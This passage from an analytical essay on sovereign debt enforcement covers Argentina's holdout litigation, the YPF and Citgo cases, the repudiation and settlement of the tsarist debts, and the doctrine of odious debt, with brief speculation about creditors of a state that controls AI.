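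The old contracts did not allow a majority to change the payment terms for everyone, so bondholders who rejected both exchanges kept their original claims. Many were small investors, but some were funds that had bought the bonds cheaply to sue. The best known was NML Capital, part of Paul Singer's hedge fund firm, Elliott Management. According to Porzecanski, NML won eleven debt-collection cases without collecting anything. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship. An international tribunal ordered the ship's release about eleven weeks later because warships are immune from seizure.

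NML had more success with the pari passu ("on equal footing") clause in the old contracts. Argentina had promised that payments on these bonds "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other unsecured foreign debts. Many lawyers thought this only prevented Argentina from giving other creditors a higher legal rank. NML argued that it also prevented Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds while paying the holdouts nothing.

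Judge Thomas Griesa of the federal court in Manhattan accepted NML's argument. In 2012 he ordered Argentina, whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds, to pay the holdouts the same fraction of what they were due, and the appeals court upheld him. The order was powerful because a small payment on the new bonds could require a much larger one to the holdouts. Suppose interest of 4 is due on a new bond with a face value of 100, while a holdout is owed 100 of overdue principal and 80 of overdue interest. If Argentina pays the 4, it has paid everything currently due on the new bond, so it must also pay the holdout the full 180.

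The order also covered the banks and clearing houses that passed Argentina's payments on to investors. In June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Argentina still deposited about $539 million with Bank of New York Mellon for the new bonds, without paying NML and its fellow plaintiffs the more than $1.3 billion it owed them. The bank held the money. When a grace period ended on 30 July, Argentina defaulted again, on bonds it had tried to pay.

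Argentina had one good reason to delay settling with NML. The new bonds entitled their holders to any better terms that it voluntarily offered others before the end of 2014, so a settlement might have cost it many times $1.3 billion. The government still did not settle after that clause expired, so the clause was probably not the main obstacle.

Mauricio Macri won the presidency in November 2015, promising to settle so that Argentina could borrow abroad again. In February 2016 his government agreed to pay the four main holdout funds about $4.65 billion, roughly 75 percent of their claims. In April it sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, which Porzecanski describes as the largest emerging-market debt sale on record, and used part of the proceeds to pay the holdouts.

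| Creditor | Means of pressure | Received per 100 of principal |
|---|---|---|
| Bondholders who accepted an exchange | None after the exchange | New bonds worth 25 to 29 at first, plus payments tied to economic growth |
| Italian small investors | A treaty arbitration that had not reached a final ruling | About 150 |
| NML Capital | The injunction | About 370 |

The table makes the gap between creditors look somewhat larger than it was. Holders who kept the growth payments did much better than 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, and some of NML's bonds had a floating interest rate that had risen above 100 percent a year. But NML still received about $2.28 billion on bonds that the economist Martín Guzmán estimates it bought for about $177 million, a return of nearly 13 times what it paid.

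### Why the injunction worked

The injunction worked by preventing Argentina from paying creditors it wanted to pay, so no one had to find or seize Argentine property. It required the old bonds to be under New York law, so that Argentina's Congress could not change them. It also required that Argentina had waived its immunity and that the payments passed through banks that obeyed American judges. In September 2014 Argentina passed a law to move payment on the new bonds to Buenos Aires, and Griesa held it in contempt of court.

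Even so, the government did not settle for a year and a half, and Porzecanski judges that the mechanism did not achieve what the plaintiffs wanted. Argentina settled only after its voters elected a government that wanted to borrow. An oil exporter with full reserves might have held out indefinitely.

The outcome supports the sanctions theory more than the reputation theory. Creditors with more power got more money, and lenders who had supposedly lost trust in Argentina ordered about four times as many bonds as it sold in April 2016. Argentina had lost access to credit mainly because a judge could intercept its payments, but this gave him leverage only because Argentina wanted to borrow.

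Other creditors will find this remedy hard to repeat. Most international bonds issued since 2014 state that equal ranking does not require equal payment, and allow a large majority of holders to bind the rest to a restructuring. When Argentina restructured about $65 billion of foreign-law bonds in 2020, such majorities bound nearly all the remaining holders.

The US government supported Argentina in all three Argentine cases that the Supreme Court disposed of in 2014, and Argentina lost each time. In one of them, the Court allowed NML to demand bank records of Argentina's assets around the world. The Justice Department had warned that foreign courts might treat the United States the same way.

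### The YPF judgment

In 2012 Argentina took a 51 percent stake in the oil company YPF from the Spanish company Repsol. YPF's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy out the other shareholders, but the government made no offer. Burford Capital, a British firm that finances lawsuits, bought the rights of two shareholders for €15 million, according to Argentina's lawyer in MercoPress' *New York court overturns $16 billion ruling against Argentina* (2026). Judge Loretta Preska awarded the plaintiffs $16.1 billion in 2023. In 2025 she ordered Argentina to hand over its YPF shares, but an appeals court suspended that order.

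On 27 March 2026 the appeals court reversed the award by two votes to one. Judge Denny Chin wrote that Argentina had committed a "knowing and flagrant violation of the promises it made to foreign investors", but that Argentine law would not have allowed the claim (Mint, *Big win for Argentina*). The full court declined to rehear the case in June (Simson, 2026, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To Rehear $16B YPF Argentina Ruling*). Preska vacated her judgment in October and closed the case. Burford had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (MercoPress, 2026, *Argentina awaits the Supreme Court after the YPF case is closed*), and also plans to seek arbitration under investment treaties.

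NML and Burford both sued Argentina in the same American court, but NML had contracts under New York law, while Burford's claim depended on Argentine law. Having an American judge hear the case did little to make a promise under the debtor's own law safer.

### The sale of Citgo's parent

Venezuela's most valuable foreign asset is Citgo, an American oil refiner that the Venezuelan state oil company, PDVSA, owns through a holding company in Delaware. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had won compensation for a gold project that Venezuela expropriated. In 2018 a Delaware court ruled that the government controlled PDVSA so closely that Crystallex could collect the government's debt from PDVSA's shares in the holding company. Other creditors followed, with claims totaling more than $20 billion.

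In November 2025 Judge Leonard Stark approved a sale for $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, which belongs to the same Elliott group as NML. The mining company Gold Reserve had offered more, but its bid left out a group of PDVSA bondholders with a possible prior claim to 50.1 percent of the shares, as Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) explains. An appeals court upheld those bonds on 27 October 2026, which made Amber's settlement with the bondholders look wise. The settlement lapses if the sale does not close by April 2027.

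A year after the order, the sale has not closed. The US Treasury must license it, and the administration has repeatedly declined to tell the courts its view. In February 2026, BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen* carried a Reuters report that the State Department was one of the main obstacles. A separate appeal against the sale is pending, and in October Venezuela asked the court to pause it while it tried to arrange repayment itself.

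On 30 November Gold Reserve asked Stark to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, and submitted a new bid of about $12.1 billion (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). Gold Reserve (2026) points out that Citgo forecasts $6.7 to $7.0 billion in cash at the end of the year, more than Amber's headline price. Gold Reserve has an interest in saying so, but the comparison suggests that a sale at the 2025 price would recover much less than Citgo is now worth.

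The delay is also related to a change in Venezuela's government. US forces removed President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and the United States recognized Delcy Rodríguez as interim leader. Under the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14373* (2026), the US Treasury holds Venezuela's oil revenue in its own accounts, the Secretary of State decides how to disburse it, and creditors may not seize any of it. A confidential audit found that $12.26 billion had been received, according to The Rio Times' *US Account Took In US$12.26B Venezuelan Oil* (2026), and the State Department says it has returned nearly all of the money to Venezuela.

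This resembles the Dominican receivership, except that in 1905 American officials set aside 55 percent of the revenue for creditors, and in 2026 they are keeping creditors away from the oil money. Investors still expect to gain. The Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela's debt restructuring* reports that one Venezuelan bond traded at 6.25 cents on the dollar in 2020 and rose to around 40 cents after Maduro's removal. China is in a weaker position. Venezuela owes it about $20 billion, much of it in loans that were supposed to be repaid in oil, and Washington now controls the oil money. So even a great power can have trouble collecting from a weak state when a rival controls that state's revenue.

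### Could anyone do this to a great power?

In these cases, outsiders forced payment only from debtors weaker than the creditors' own state. Creditors would have to win a war to put officials in charge of American or Chinese taxes, and since both countries have nuclear weapons, nobody would try it over a debt.

The injunction that stopped Argentina's payments would also be useless against the US Treasury. The Treasury issues its bonds under American law and pays them through the Federal Reserve's electronic system, so the first bank to handle the money belongs to the debtor. An American judge could in theory give the Federal Reserve orders, but Congress can withdraw the right to sue, as it did in 1935 for gold-clause claims. A foreign judge could order a clearing house in Brussels to hold back the Treasury's payments, but this would do more harm to the investors who use it than to the Treasury.

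Seizing property is hardly more promising, because a great power keeps most of its property at home and much of the rest is immune from seizure. American courts have dismissed suits over Tsarist and pre-1949 Chinese bonds. They have also made it harder to sue a foreign state for taking property. In a 2025 case against Hungary, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to trace the proceeds to the United States, not just claim that the state had mixed the money with its other funds. Even when a court approves a sale, as in the Citgo case, the host government can still block it.

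Governments can reach assets that private creditors cannot. In 2022 the United States, European countries and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so a large enough coalition can freeze the foreign holdings of even a nuclear-armed great power. But these governments acted because Russia had invaded Ukraine. They seem unlikely to do the same over unpaid pensions or bonds, and a government planning to break its promises could bring its reserves home beforehand.

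The US Justice Department opposed the seizure of Argentina's YPF shares partly because foreign courts might issue similar orders against American assets overseas. For a state that controls AI, the assets at risk might include data centers that its companies own abroad. Private companies' property is normally safe from their government's creditors. But the Delaware court let Crystallex collect from PDVSA because Venezuela's government controlled the company so closely, and if a government commandeered its AI companies, foreign creditors would have grounds for the same argument. The country hosting the data centers would then have to decide whether collecting the debt was worth the risk of losing access to the AI.

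## The Bolshevik repudiation and what its bondholders recovered

In early 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government cancelled the tsars' debts. The economy had collapsed and a civil war was starting, yet within thirty years the Soviet Union was one of the two strongest states in the world. The case is a test of what a claim is worth when revolutionaries overthrow the government that owed it and then build a powerful state.

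### Who held the debt

French savers had lent the most. Their government wanted Russia as an ally against Germany and encouraged small investors all over France to buy Russian bonds. Denza and Poulsen (2023), in *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, report that French holders registered 1.6 million individual claims after the war, worth more than 11 billion francs. France had put about 4.5 percent of its private wealth into Russia. In Britain the largest creditor was the government, which had made war loans of £500 to £600 million. Private claimants there filed 38,000 claims, and they included servants, barbers and tailors. (Eileen Denza was the Foreign Office lawyer who negotiated the British settlement, so the article is well informed but not quite neutral.)

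The repudiation decree cancelled about 60 billion rubles of debt, 16 billion of it foreign, according to *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*, by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. At the prewar rate of about 9.5 rubles to the pound, the total was worth some £6.3 billion and the foreign part £1.7 billion. Denza and Poulsen put the inherited debt at £3.3 trillion without explaining the figure. Inflation doesn't account for the difference, because British prices have risen roughly fiftyfold since 1918, which would make £6.3 billion a little over £300 billion today. They may have meant £3.3 billion.

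Sources also give different dates for the decree: 28 January, 3 February and 8 February 1918. Russia changed its calendar that February, which probably explains some of the disagreement, since 28 January in the old calendar was 10 February in the new one.

The Bolsheviks said that they had not borrowed the money and that much of it had paid for a war they opposed. In 1921 Georgy Chicherin, the foreign commissar, told the Allied governments that no people had to pay "for the chains it had borne", a version of the legal doctrine of odious debt. Toussaint (2017) points out in *Russian loans never die* that the workers' council in the Russian capital had warned lenders in December 1905 by repudiating a planned loan, and that banks in Paris sold it to the public the following June anyway.

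Russia could not have paid its foreign debt in 1918, so it would have defaulted even if the Bolsheviks had not repudiated the debt. At 5 percent, interest came to about 800 million rubles a year, more than half of what the country had earned from exports in 1913, and exports had since collapsed. The Allied governments accepted that Russia could not repay much for decades.

### Why the bonds kept their price

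Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, tracked the daily Paris price of a fifty-year, 5 percent Russian bond issued in 1906. The day after the Bolsheviks cancelled the debt by decree, the bond still traded at 55 percent of its face value. It never fell below 45 percent before the end of 1919, and at one point it reached 66.5 percent.

The Russian bond's price of 55 implies that investors expected to receive roughly half of what Russia had promised. A French government bond that paid 3 percent and cost 63 yielded about 4.8 percent a year, and at that yield a safe bond with the Russian bond's terms would have been worth about 103. Toussaint notes that French government bonds then traded at 61 to 65 percent of face value and concludes that the gap between the Russian and French prices was slim, but the bonds he compares paid different rates of interest.

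Oosterlinck matched the price changes with the news to find out what investors were hoping for.

| News | Change in the bond's price |
|---|---|
| January 1918: rumors that the Bolsheviks will repudiate | Down 8.9 percent in a week |
| February 1918: the decree | None that day |
| April 1918: rumors of a counter-revolution | Up 8.7 percent in a day |
| September 1918: Ukraine promises to pay some interest, and the final Allied offensive begins in France | Up 5.3 percent in a day |
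| December 1918: the Bolsheviks offer to discuss the debt | Up 9.2 percent in a week |
| October 1919: General Denikin's anti-Bolshevik army advances towards Moscow | Up 8.0 percent in three days |
| December 1919: a revolt breaks out against Admiral Kolchak, the anti-Bolshevik leader in Siberia | Down 5.9 percent in three days |

Investors hoped most of all that the Whites, the Bolsheviks' opponents in the civil war, would win, because White leaders had promised to honor the debt. In 1919 the bond's price rose and fell as the White armies gained and lost ground. Some investors expected the countries that broke away from Russia to take on a share of the debt, as an 1878 treaty had required of states that left the Ottoman Empire. Others expected the French government to pay. It had covered Russia's interest payments during the First World War, and in the 1860s it had refunded about half of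 what its citizens lost on loans to Maximilian, the emperor whom France had installed in Mexico. Early Soviet offers to pay also moved the price, but investors stopped reacting to such offers after the early ones came to nothing.

Oosterlinck calls this a "peso problem", in which prices reflect events that could well have happened but did not. The explanation is convincing, though the data have weaknesses. Trading was often thin, nobody recorded the volumes, and news from Russia could take weeks to reach Paris. The price also sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect, rising after the Bolsheviks killed the tsar and falling on the day Kolchak captured Perm.

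The Whites lost, and from 1920 the Soviet government signed treaties that released Poland and the Baltic states from any share of the debt. How much a bondholder recovered in those years depended mostly on his own government. Japan bought back its citizens' Russian bonds in full. Italy exchanged its citizens' Russian bonds for Italian ones at about half of face value. Britain gave twelve-year bonds for £10 million of Russian Treasury bills but thought a wider rescue would set a dangerous precedent. France stopped paying the interest on Russian bonds after Russia made peace with Germany in March 1918, then let holders use that year's unpaid interest coupons to cover up to half the price of bonds in a new French war loan.

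In peace negotiations with Germany, whose troops had occupied much of western Russia, the Soviet government recognized the bonds that Germans held. It shipped gold worth 121 million rubles to Berlin before Germany's defeat ended the payments. Oosterlinck says that German bondholders got all their money back, while Denza and Poulsen find it unclear whether they received any of the gold. The agreement alone is good evidence for the sanctions theory, because a government that had cancelled every foreign loan on principle made an exception for the creditor whose army was in the country.

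### Creditor governments choose trade

The Allies also sent troops to Russia, at first to keep it fighting Germany. Britain sent about 40,000, and France, Japan and the United States sent forces too. The Allies kept supporting the Whites after Germany's defeat. Toussaint, who opposes the debt and sympathizes with the repudiation, sees French financial interests as a strong motive, alongside the wish to suppress revolution. The intervention recovered nothing for bondholders, and it gave the Soviet government a claim for damages against its own creditors.

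By 1920 Britain had high unemployment, and its manufacturers wanted to sell to Russia. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, reminded his cabinet that whatever the holders of Russian securities wanted, "the pressure from the Midlands is all the other way." In the trade agreement of March 1921 Britain ended its blockade, and the Soviet government acknowledged only some trade debts. The Soviets also promised not to claim the deposits that the old regime had left at Barings, a London bank, and Britain promised not to give them to creditors.

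Later that year Chicherin offered to recognize the prewar debts if the Allies gave Russia loans and full diplomatic recognition. The requirement for new loans makes such an offer less valuable to creditors. If they lend 100 and get back 30 on the old debt, the 30 comes out of their own loan, and they now depend on the same government to repay the 100.

The governments met at Genoa in the spring of 1922. The Soviet negotiator Maxim Litvinov said that the Allies were claiming 65 billion gold francs, that Russia was claiming 125 billion for the damage done by the intervention and the blockade, and that he could not go home with less than 20 billion. The Soviets cited an 1872 arbitration that made Britain pay the United States $15.5 million because a Confederate raider, the *Alabama*, had sailed from an English port during the American Civil War. Denza and Poulsen reject the comparison because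 Britain declared itself neutral in the American war but never in the Russian one. They agree, however, that the intervention was illegal.

Lloyd George proposed to cancel part of the war debts, delay payment of the prewar debts for ten years, and let arbitrators settle the claims between governments. The Soviets refused arbitration, and France would not bargain over the principle that states must pay. John Maynard Keynes, who covered the conference for a newspaper, wrote that "Bolshevik doctrine is cheap" and thought the Soviets would recognize the debts if they were offered enough in return.

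A Labour government gave the Soviet Union full recognition in 1924, which under English law entitled the Soviet government to the old regime's property in Britain. The two countries also signed treaties that provided for a commission to examine private claims and a British loan once creditors had a settlement. The Conservatives won power later that year and refused to ratify the treaties. By then Britain had ended its blockade and granted recognition, the two things Moscow most wanted from it apart from loans, and bondholders had received nothing.

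The bondholders' case had another weakness, which ministers kept secret. In 1924 the Foreign Office's legal adviser wrote privately that Britain would struggle to defend its intervention in Russia after Germany's defeat if the matter went before an independent tribunal. In a 1972 review, Denza found no legal justification for any major part of the intervention. Because the government was negotiating for the bondholders, it could set off their claims against its own liability for the intervention, and it eventually did.

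Soviet negotiators meanwhile asked for documents on each of the thousands of claims, knowing that few claimants had them. In the 1930s a British creditors' association pointed to the Soviet Union's oil, gold and favorable trade balance and called it "not an impoverished debtor but a deliberate defaulter." The association had an interest in saying so, but by then the country could probably have paid something. In 1939 Britain proposed that both sides cancel their claims and that the Barings deposits go to British claimants. Litvinov broadly agreed but refused Britain's request for an extra payment, and war broke out soon after.

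British ministers often discussed seizing the deposits without Soviet consent. Before the war, they feared that this would damage London's reputation as a place to keep money. After the war, they feared that Moscow would stop paying the roughly £40 million it owed for power stations and other equipment, which Britain had supplied on credit under a 1941 agreement. Britain's new lending thus protected the Soviet Union from its older creditors.

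British claimants who lost property when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 did better. Those countries' central banks had deposited gold in London, and under a 1968 settlement Britain used it to pay the claimants about 43 percent of their losses. The Soviet Union paid nothing, and Britain gave it £500,000 to spend on British shoes, clothing and other goods. After the Baltic states regained independence, Britain repaid them for the gold, so British taxpayers bore the cost.

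### Britain's settlement of 1986

In the 1980s the price of Soviet oil exports fell, and Moscow wanted to sell bonds in London. The Treasury and the Bank of England refused to allow sterling bonds until the two governments settled the old debts. Talks resumed in 1986, and the foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 July.

Each government dropped its claims, including the Soviet claim of £2.05 billion for the intervention. Britain could distribute the old regime's deposits to its own claimants, except for £2.65 million, which went to the Soviet Union. Denza chose that sum because it seemed enough to close the deal, and the Bank of England's representative said it had "a certain spurious authenticity."

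The authorities accepted 3,677 claims and paid £62.4 million, or 55 percent of the face value of the bonds and property. Denza and Poulsen estimate that this was only about 2 percent of what British investors were owed after allowing for inflation. Adding interest instead gives a similar figure. At 5 percent compounded for 69 years, a debt of 100 grows to about 2,900, and 55 is 1.9 percent of that. The haircut data described earlier record a 100 percent loss for Russia's creditors, which is a reasonable approximation.

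Even the 55 percent came from the Barings deposits rather than the Soviet budget. Most of those deposits traced back to money the British government had lent Russia during the First World War.

The settlement supports the reputation theory less than it appears to. The Soviet Union did settle an old default in order to borrow, but private lenders had not shut it out. London bankers were eager to arrange Soviet bonds, and officials blocked them. A ban by the creditors' government is closer to a mild sanction than to a loss of reputation, and this one worked because the Soviet Union had come to need the money.

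### What American and French holders received

When President Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union in November 1933, Litvinov assigned to the United States the Soviet claims to old Russian assets there. The US government collected about $9 million and shared it among certified claimants in 1959. Holders of Russia's 1916 dollar bonds later said they had received about 4 percent of the bonds' value.

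France waited longest, until November 1996, when Russia agreed to pay it $400 million. Russia completed the payments in 2000. Aris (2026), in *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit*, gives the sum as 400 million francs, about $80 million, but Denza and Poulsen, and Kancelaria Skarbiec, give it in dollars. Aris counts about 300,000 French holders. An equal split of the $400 million would have given each about $1,300, though people with more bonds presumably received more.

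| Holders | Agreement | Where the money came from | Amount | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1933, paid in 1959 | Old Russian assets in the United States | About $9 million | About 4 percent on the 1916 bonds, by the holders' account |
| British | 1986, paid from 1987 to 1993 | Old Russian deposits in British banks | £62.4 million | 55 percent of face value, or about 2 percent of what was owed |
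| French | 1996 and 1997, paid by 2000 | The Russian government | $400 million | Less than 10 percent of estimated claims |

The French holders were the only group in the table whom Russia paid with new money. In the 1990s its government wanted foreign loans and good relations with the West, and it joined the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. France also lifted its ban on buying Russian government bonds after receiving the payments. Denza and Poulsen write that Russia admitted liability for the tsarist debts in 1996. But according to Kancelaria Skarbiec, the agreement, signed in May 1997, states that the payments are not an admission of liability, and the treaty text is the better guide.

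### Noble Capital's lawsuit

In June 2025 Noble Capital RSD, a Delaware company, sued Russia in Washington for $225.8 billion over the $25 million in dollar bonds that the imperial government sold in 1916 through the National City Bank of New York. The company claims to own the whole issue, according to *U.S. Investment Fund Sues Russia Over $225Bln in Unpaid Tsarist-Era Debts*, a report in The Moscow Times. Russia's lawyers say it holds a single $1,000 bond, bought online for about $50. The court has not decided who is right.

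The bonds contained a gold clause, and gold cost about 160 times as much in June 2025 as in 1916, which turns $25 million into about $4 billion. Simple interest at the bonds' 5.5 percent since 1921 would raise this to about $27 billion, and interest compounded yearly to about $1 trillion, so neither method gives $225.8 billion. Congress cancelled gold clauses in 1933. If American law governs the bonds, Russia could presumably pay in ordinary dollars, and the whole issue with simple interest would come to about $167 million.

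Russia demanded in January 2026 that the company withdraw the suit. The company refused, and Russia asked the court on 28 January to dismiss the case. Deputy finance minister Vladimir Kolychev said Russia had no duty to pay tsarist debts, according to Lenta.ru's *Американский фонд отказался отзывать иск против России из-за «царских долгов»* (2026). No court had published a ruling on the motion by 8 September 2026.

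An earlier suit over the same bonds failed in 1987, when a New York court held that the 1976 immunity law did not cover events from before 1952. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2004 in a case against Austria, so Noble Capital can argue that the question is open again. It can also argue that the bonds were payable in New York, a fact that helped the creditors in *Weltover*. Russia replies that the 1987 judgment still binds later owners, that the decision not to pay was made abroad, and that a collector who buys an old bond online has suffered no loss in the United States. Russia has also reserved the argument that the claim expired decades ago.

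Noble Capital also argues that Russia accepted the debts by paying British and French holders. These settlements only weakly support the claim, since the British money came from old deposits and the French agreement disclaimed liability. Even if Noble Capital wins, it might recover little. Only about $5 billion of Russia's frozen assets are in the United States, Congress has authorized the president to use them for Ukraine, and creditors cannot seize the central bank's reserves.

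### What the refusal saved and what it cost

Repudiation saved the Soviet Union less than the full 16 billion rubles, because the country would have defaulted anyway. Creditors have lost about 60 percent on average in defaults that overlapped with wars or revolutions, so a more ordinary settlement might have left about 6.4 billion rubles to pay. Interest on that at 5 percent would have been 320 million rubles a year, or about a fifth of Russia's exports in 1913, which is a rough measure of what repudiation saved each year once the country had recovered.

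The repudiation hurt trade less than one might expect. Russia's share of world trade in the 1920s was less than a third of its 1914 level, but war, civil war and the state's monopoly of foreign trade would have reduced it even if the government had honored its debts. Britain was trading with the Soviet Union again three years after the decree, and by the early 1930s it was buying more from the Soviet Union than it sold there.

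Losing credit probably hurt the Soviet Union most in the 1920s, when it needed foreign machinery and other governments could borrow easily in New York and London. It had to pay for much of that machinery with exports, and it kept exporting grain during the famine of 1932 and 1933. Foreign loans might have eased the pressure on the peasants, though Stalin had other reasons for taking their grain. From the 1930s to the 1950s the bond markets were closed to most foreign governments, including some that had paid their debts, so exclusion made little difference to the Soviet Union. After that, the Cold War would have limited Western lending to it even if it had always paid.

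Refusing to pay seems to have left the government better off financially. It could make its own people bear the hardship of going without loans, and creditor governments did not require payment before trading with it or recognizing it.

Holders of claims on a state that controls AI would face the same difficulty if a new regime took power and cancelled the state's debts. Foreign governments that wanted access to its AI would probably trade first and leave the debts for later, as Britain did in 1921. The Soviet Union settled only after its oil income fell, and a government with a large and growing income from AI might never need money badly enough to settle.

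## Whether a new regime owes the old regime's debts

The Bolsheviks defended their repudiation by saying that the tsars, not the Russian people, had borrowed the money. According to Denza and Poulsen, Britain and France declared in March 1918 that no authority in Russia could cancel the debts, because a nation is responsible for the acts of its government whoever governs it later. That was the ordinary rule of international law. When a state changes its government (government succession), the new government inherits all the state's debts. When territory changes hands or a state breaks up (state succession), the debts usually pass to whoever takes the territory, but the rules are looser.

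### Why debts outlive governments

Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson (2007), in *The Dilemma of Odious Debts*, give two reasons for the rule. One is that later citizens often benefit from what the loan paid for. Someone born after a city borrowed to build a bridge helps repay the loan but can also use the bridge. The other is that nobody would lend to a state if the next election or revolution could cancel the loan. A company's debts likewise survive a complete change of directors and shareholders. But shareholders don't owe what a bankrupt company leaves unpaid, whereas a state's citizens inherit its debts.

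Thomas Jefferson thought it unfair to hold people to debts they had no say in. In 1789 he calculated from life tables that a 21-year-old could expect to live another 34 years, and proposed that public debts lapse after that time. His plan was unworkable because people are born continuously, not in separate generations.

When territory changes hands, governments usually bargain over the debts. The United States took over and settled the debts of Texas after annexing it in 1845, and in 1991 other governments pressed Russia to assume the debts of the whole Soviet Union. The Ottoman Empire stopped paying during the First World War and then broke up. The peace treaty of 1923 divided its debt among the successor states. Turkey took the largest share, renegotiated it in 1933 and finished paying in 1954. The haircut data record the empire's default as a total loss, presumably because the empire itself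 never settled.

### Cuba, Costa Rica and Sack's three conditions

Spain gave up Cuba after losing a war with the United States in 1898. At the peace talks, it asked the Americans to take over loans that the Spanish crown had secured on Cuban revenue, along with salaries and pensions due in Cuba. Its negotiators said Spain had always kept Cuba's budget separate and had borrowed to cover the colony's deficits, so these obligations should pass with the island.

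The Americans replied that the loans had not benefited Cuba, and that Spain had spent some of the money to suppress Cuban rebellions. They added that Cubans had never consented to the loans, and that the lenders had known the risk. Neither the United States nor Cuba assumed the debts. Spain never conceded the argument, but it had lost the war and could not insist. Britain was only slightly more generous when it annexed the Boer republics of South Africa in 1900. It accepted their prewar debts but refused those they had taken on to fight Britain, much as the United States had refused the Confederacy's debts.

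The other main precedent is an arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fled in August 1919, and the restored government annulled his contracts. Britain brought a claim on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in notes that Tinoco's government had issued. Costa Rica argued that an unconstitutional government could not bind the state. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, rejected that argument, ruling that a government that actually controls a country can bind it, however it came to power.

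The bank still lost. In the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), Taft traced the claim to $200,000 that the bank paid out on 2 August 1919, shortly before Tinoco fled. Half went to Tinoco for the expenses of a "trip abroad", and half went to his brother as four years' salary and expenses for a post as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank had to show it had supplied money for legitimate government use, and he found that it knew the brothers would keep this money. But Costa Rica had already obtained a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's estate, and Taft ordered it to hand the mortgage to the bank.

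In 1927 Alexander Sack, a Russian jurist who had worked in the tsar's finance ministry, drew on such cases to define odious debt. A successor could refuse a debt if three conditions all held:

- A despotic government contracted the debt, so the population had not consented to it.
- The money did not serve the interests of the state.
- The lender knew this.

Sack wanted an international tribunal to decide whether a new government could refuse the old regime's debts, with the new government bearing the burden of proof. He otherwise favored holding new governments strictly to their predecessors' debts, and he ridiculed the Soviet case for repudiation.

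Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010) find that the precedents support the conditions about benefit and knowledge but not the one about consent. The Costa Rica case plainly fits this finding, since Taft treated the regime's legitimacy as irrelevant. The Americans argued in 1898 that Cubans had not consented, but no judge ruled on the argument. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, no court has adopted the doctrine as a rule of law.

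### Modern versions of the doctrine

Interest in odious debt revived in 2003, when the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein and Iraq had about $125 billion in unpaid debts. Many commentators wanted to cancel the debts because the regime had been odious, without examining each loan. Buchheit and colleagues object that someone would then have to decide which governments are odious, and that even a bad government may borrow for good purposes. They imagine a dictator who borrows $50 million for a children's hospital and takes a 5 percent cut. Gulati and Ben-Shahar (2007), in *Partially Odious Debts?*, would make creditors bear only the share of a loan that served odious purposes. On the simplest reading, the hospital's lender would lose $2.5 million and could collect the other $47.5 million.

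Buchheit and colleagues prefer to rely on ordinary domestic law. If an employee borrows in his employer's name to enrich himself, and the lender knows it, the employer can refuse to pay. A new government could make the same argument about a dictator's loans. It would still have to prove what a bank knew years earlier, and the bank could reply that the state's own officials took part in the fraud.

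Jeff King, a law professor based in Britain, was less cautious, arguing in a 2016 book that state practice does support a doctrine of odious debt. He proposed defining odiousness by existing international law, so that a population would not have to repay a loan knowingly made to finance a serious breach of that law, such as a war of aggression. This definition would give a judge clearer guidance than the word "despotic", but a lender's knowledge would be as hard to prove as before.

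Odette Lienau argues in a 2014 book that the rule of continuity was much more contested after the First World War than lawyers now assume. In her account, bankers and governments were then open to the idea that a debt's legitimacy mattered, and the rule became strict only after 1945, as creditors became more united. If she is right, lenders' judgments of a defaulter's reputation depend partly on what they think it owed in the first place. Taft's award gives her some support, since he upheld continuity and still rejected the bank's claim.

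### Will every successor call its debts odious?

The main objection to the doctrine is that any new government would have a reason to call inherited debts odious, and lenders would then stop lending even to decent governments. *Odious Debt* (Jayachandran and Kremer, 2004) tries to meet this objection by proposing that regimes be judged before they borrow. The UN Security Council, for example, could declare that any future loan to a named dictator will not bind his successors. The United States and the European Union would then change their laws so that creditors could not seize a successor's assets over those loans.

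Bulow and Rogoff's savings argument implies that lenders would then refuse to lend to the dictator, since his successor could default and save abroad safely. The ban would need no policing, unlike a trade embargo, which suppliers are tempted to break. Some banks might still offer short loans. But if the dictator has a one in five chance of losing power before the loan is due, a lender who wants a 5 percent expected return must charge 31 percent interest (1.05 ÷ 0.8 = 1.31).

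The timing matters because a tribunal that rules after the money is spent is deciding who bears a loss. If it cares more about the debtor's people, it may cancel sound loans, and if it cares more about creditors, it may enforce bad ones. A ban imposed before the loan costs lenders very little, because they can lend elsewhere, so even a biased tribunal has little reason to misjudge. Ruling in advance seems a good answer for future loans, but it does nothing for existing debts and doesn't stop powerful states from protecting friendly dictators. Jayachandran and Kremer think the major powers would probably have shielded Saddam Hussein while he was borrowing.

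In practice, successor governments have been reluctant to make this argument. Nicaragua's Sandinistas planned to repudiate the debts of the dictator Anastasio Somoza until their Cuban allies warned them that it would alienate the West. South Africa's government distanced itself from a campaign against apartheid-era debts because it wanted to please investors. Iraq won an 80 percent reduction without claiming that its debts were odious. The Bush administration had briefly liked the idea but dropped it because, Gulati told a UVA Law podcast, officials such as Vice President Dick Cheney realized that the United States was the creditor on too many such debts. These cases suggest that the flood of claims the objection predicts is unlikely while new governments still need lenders and allies.

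### Ecuador's audit

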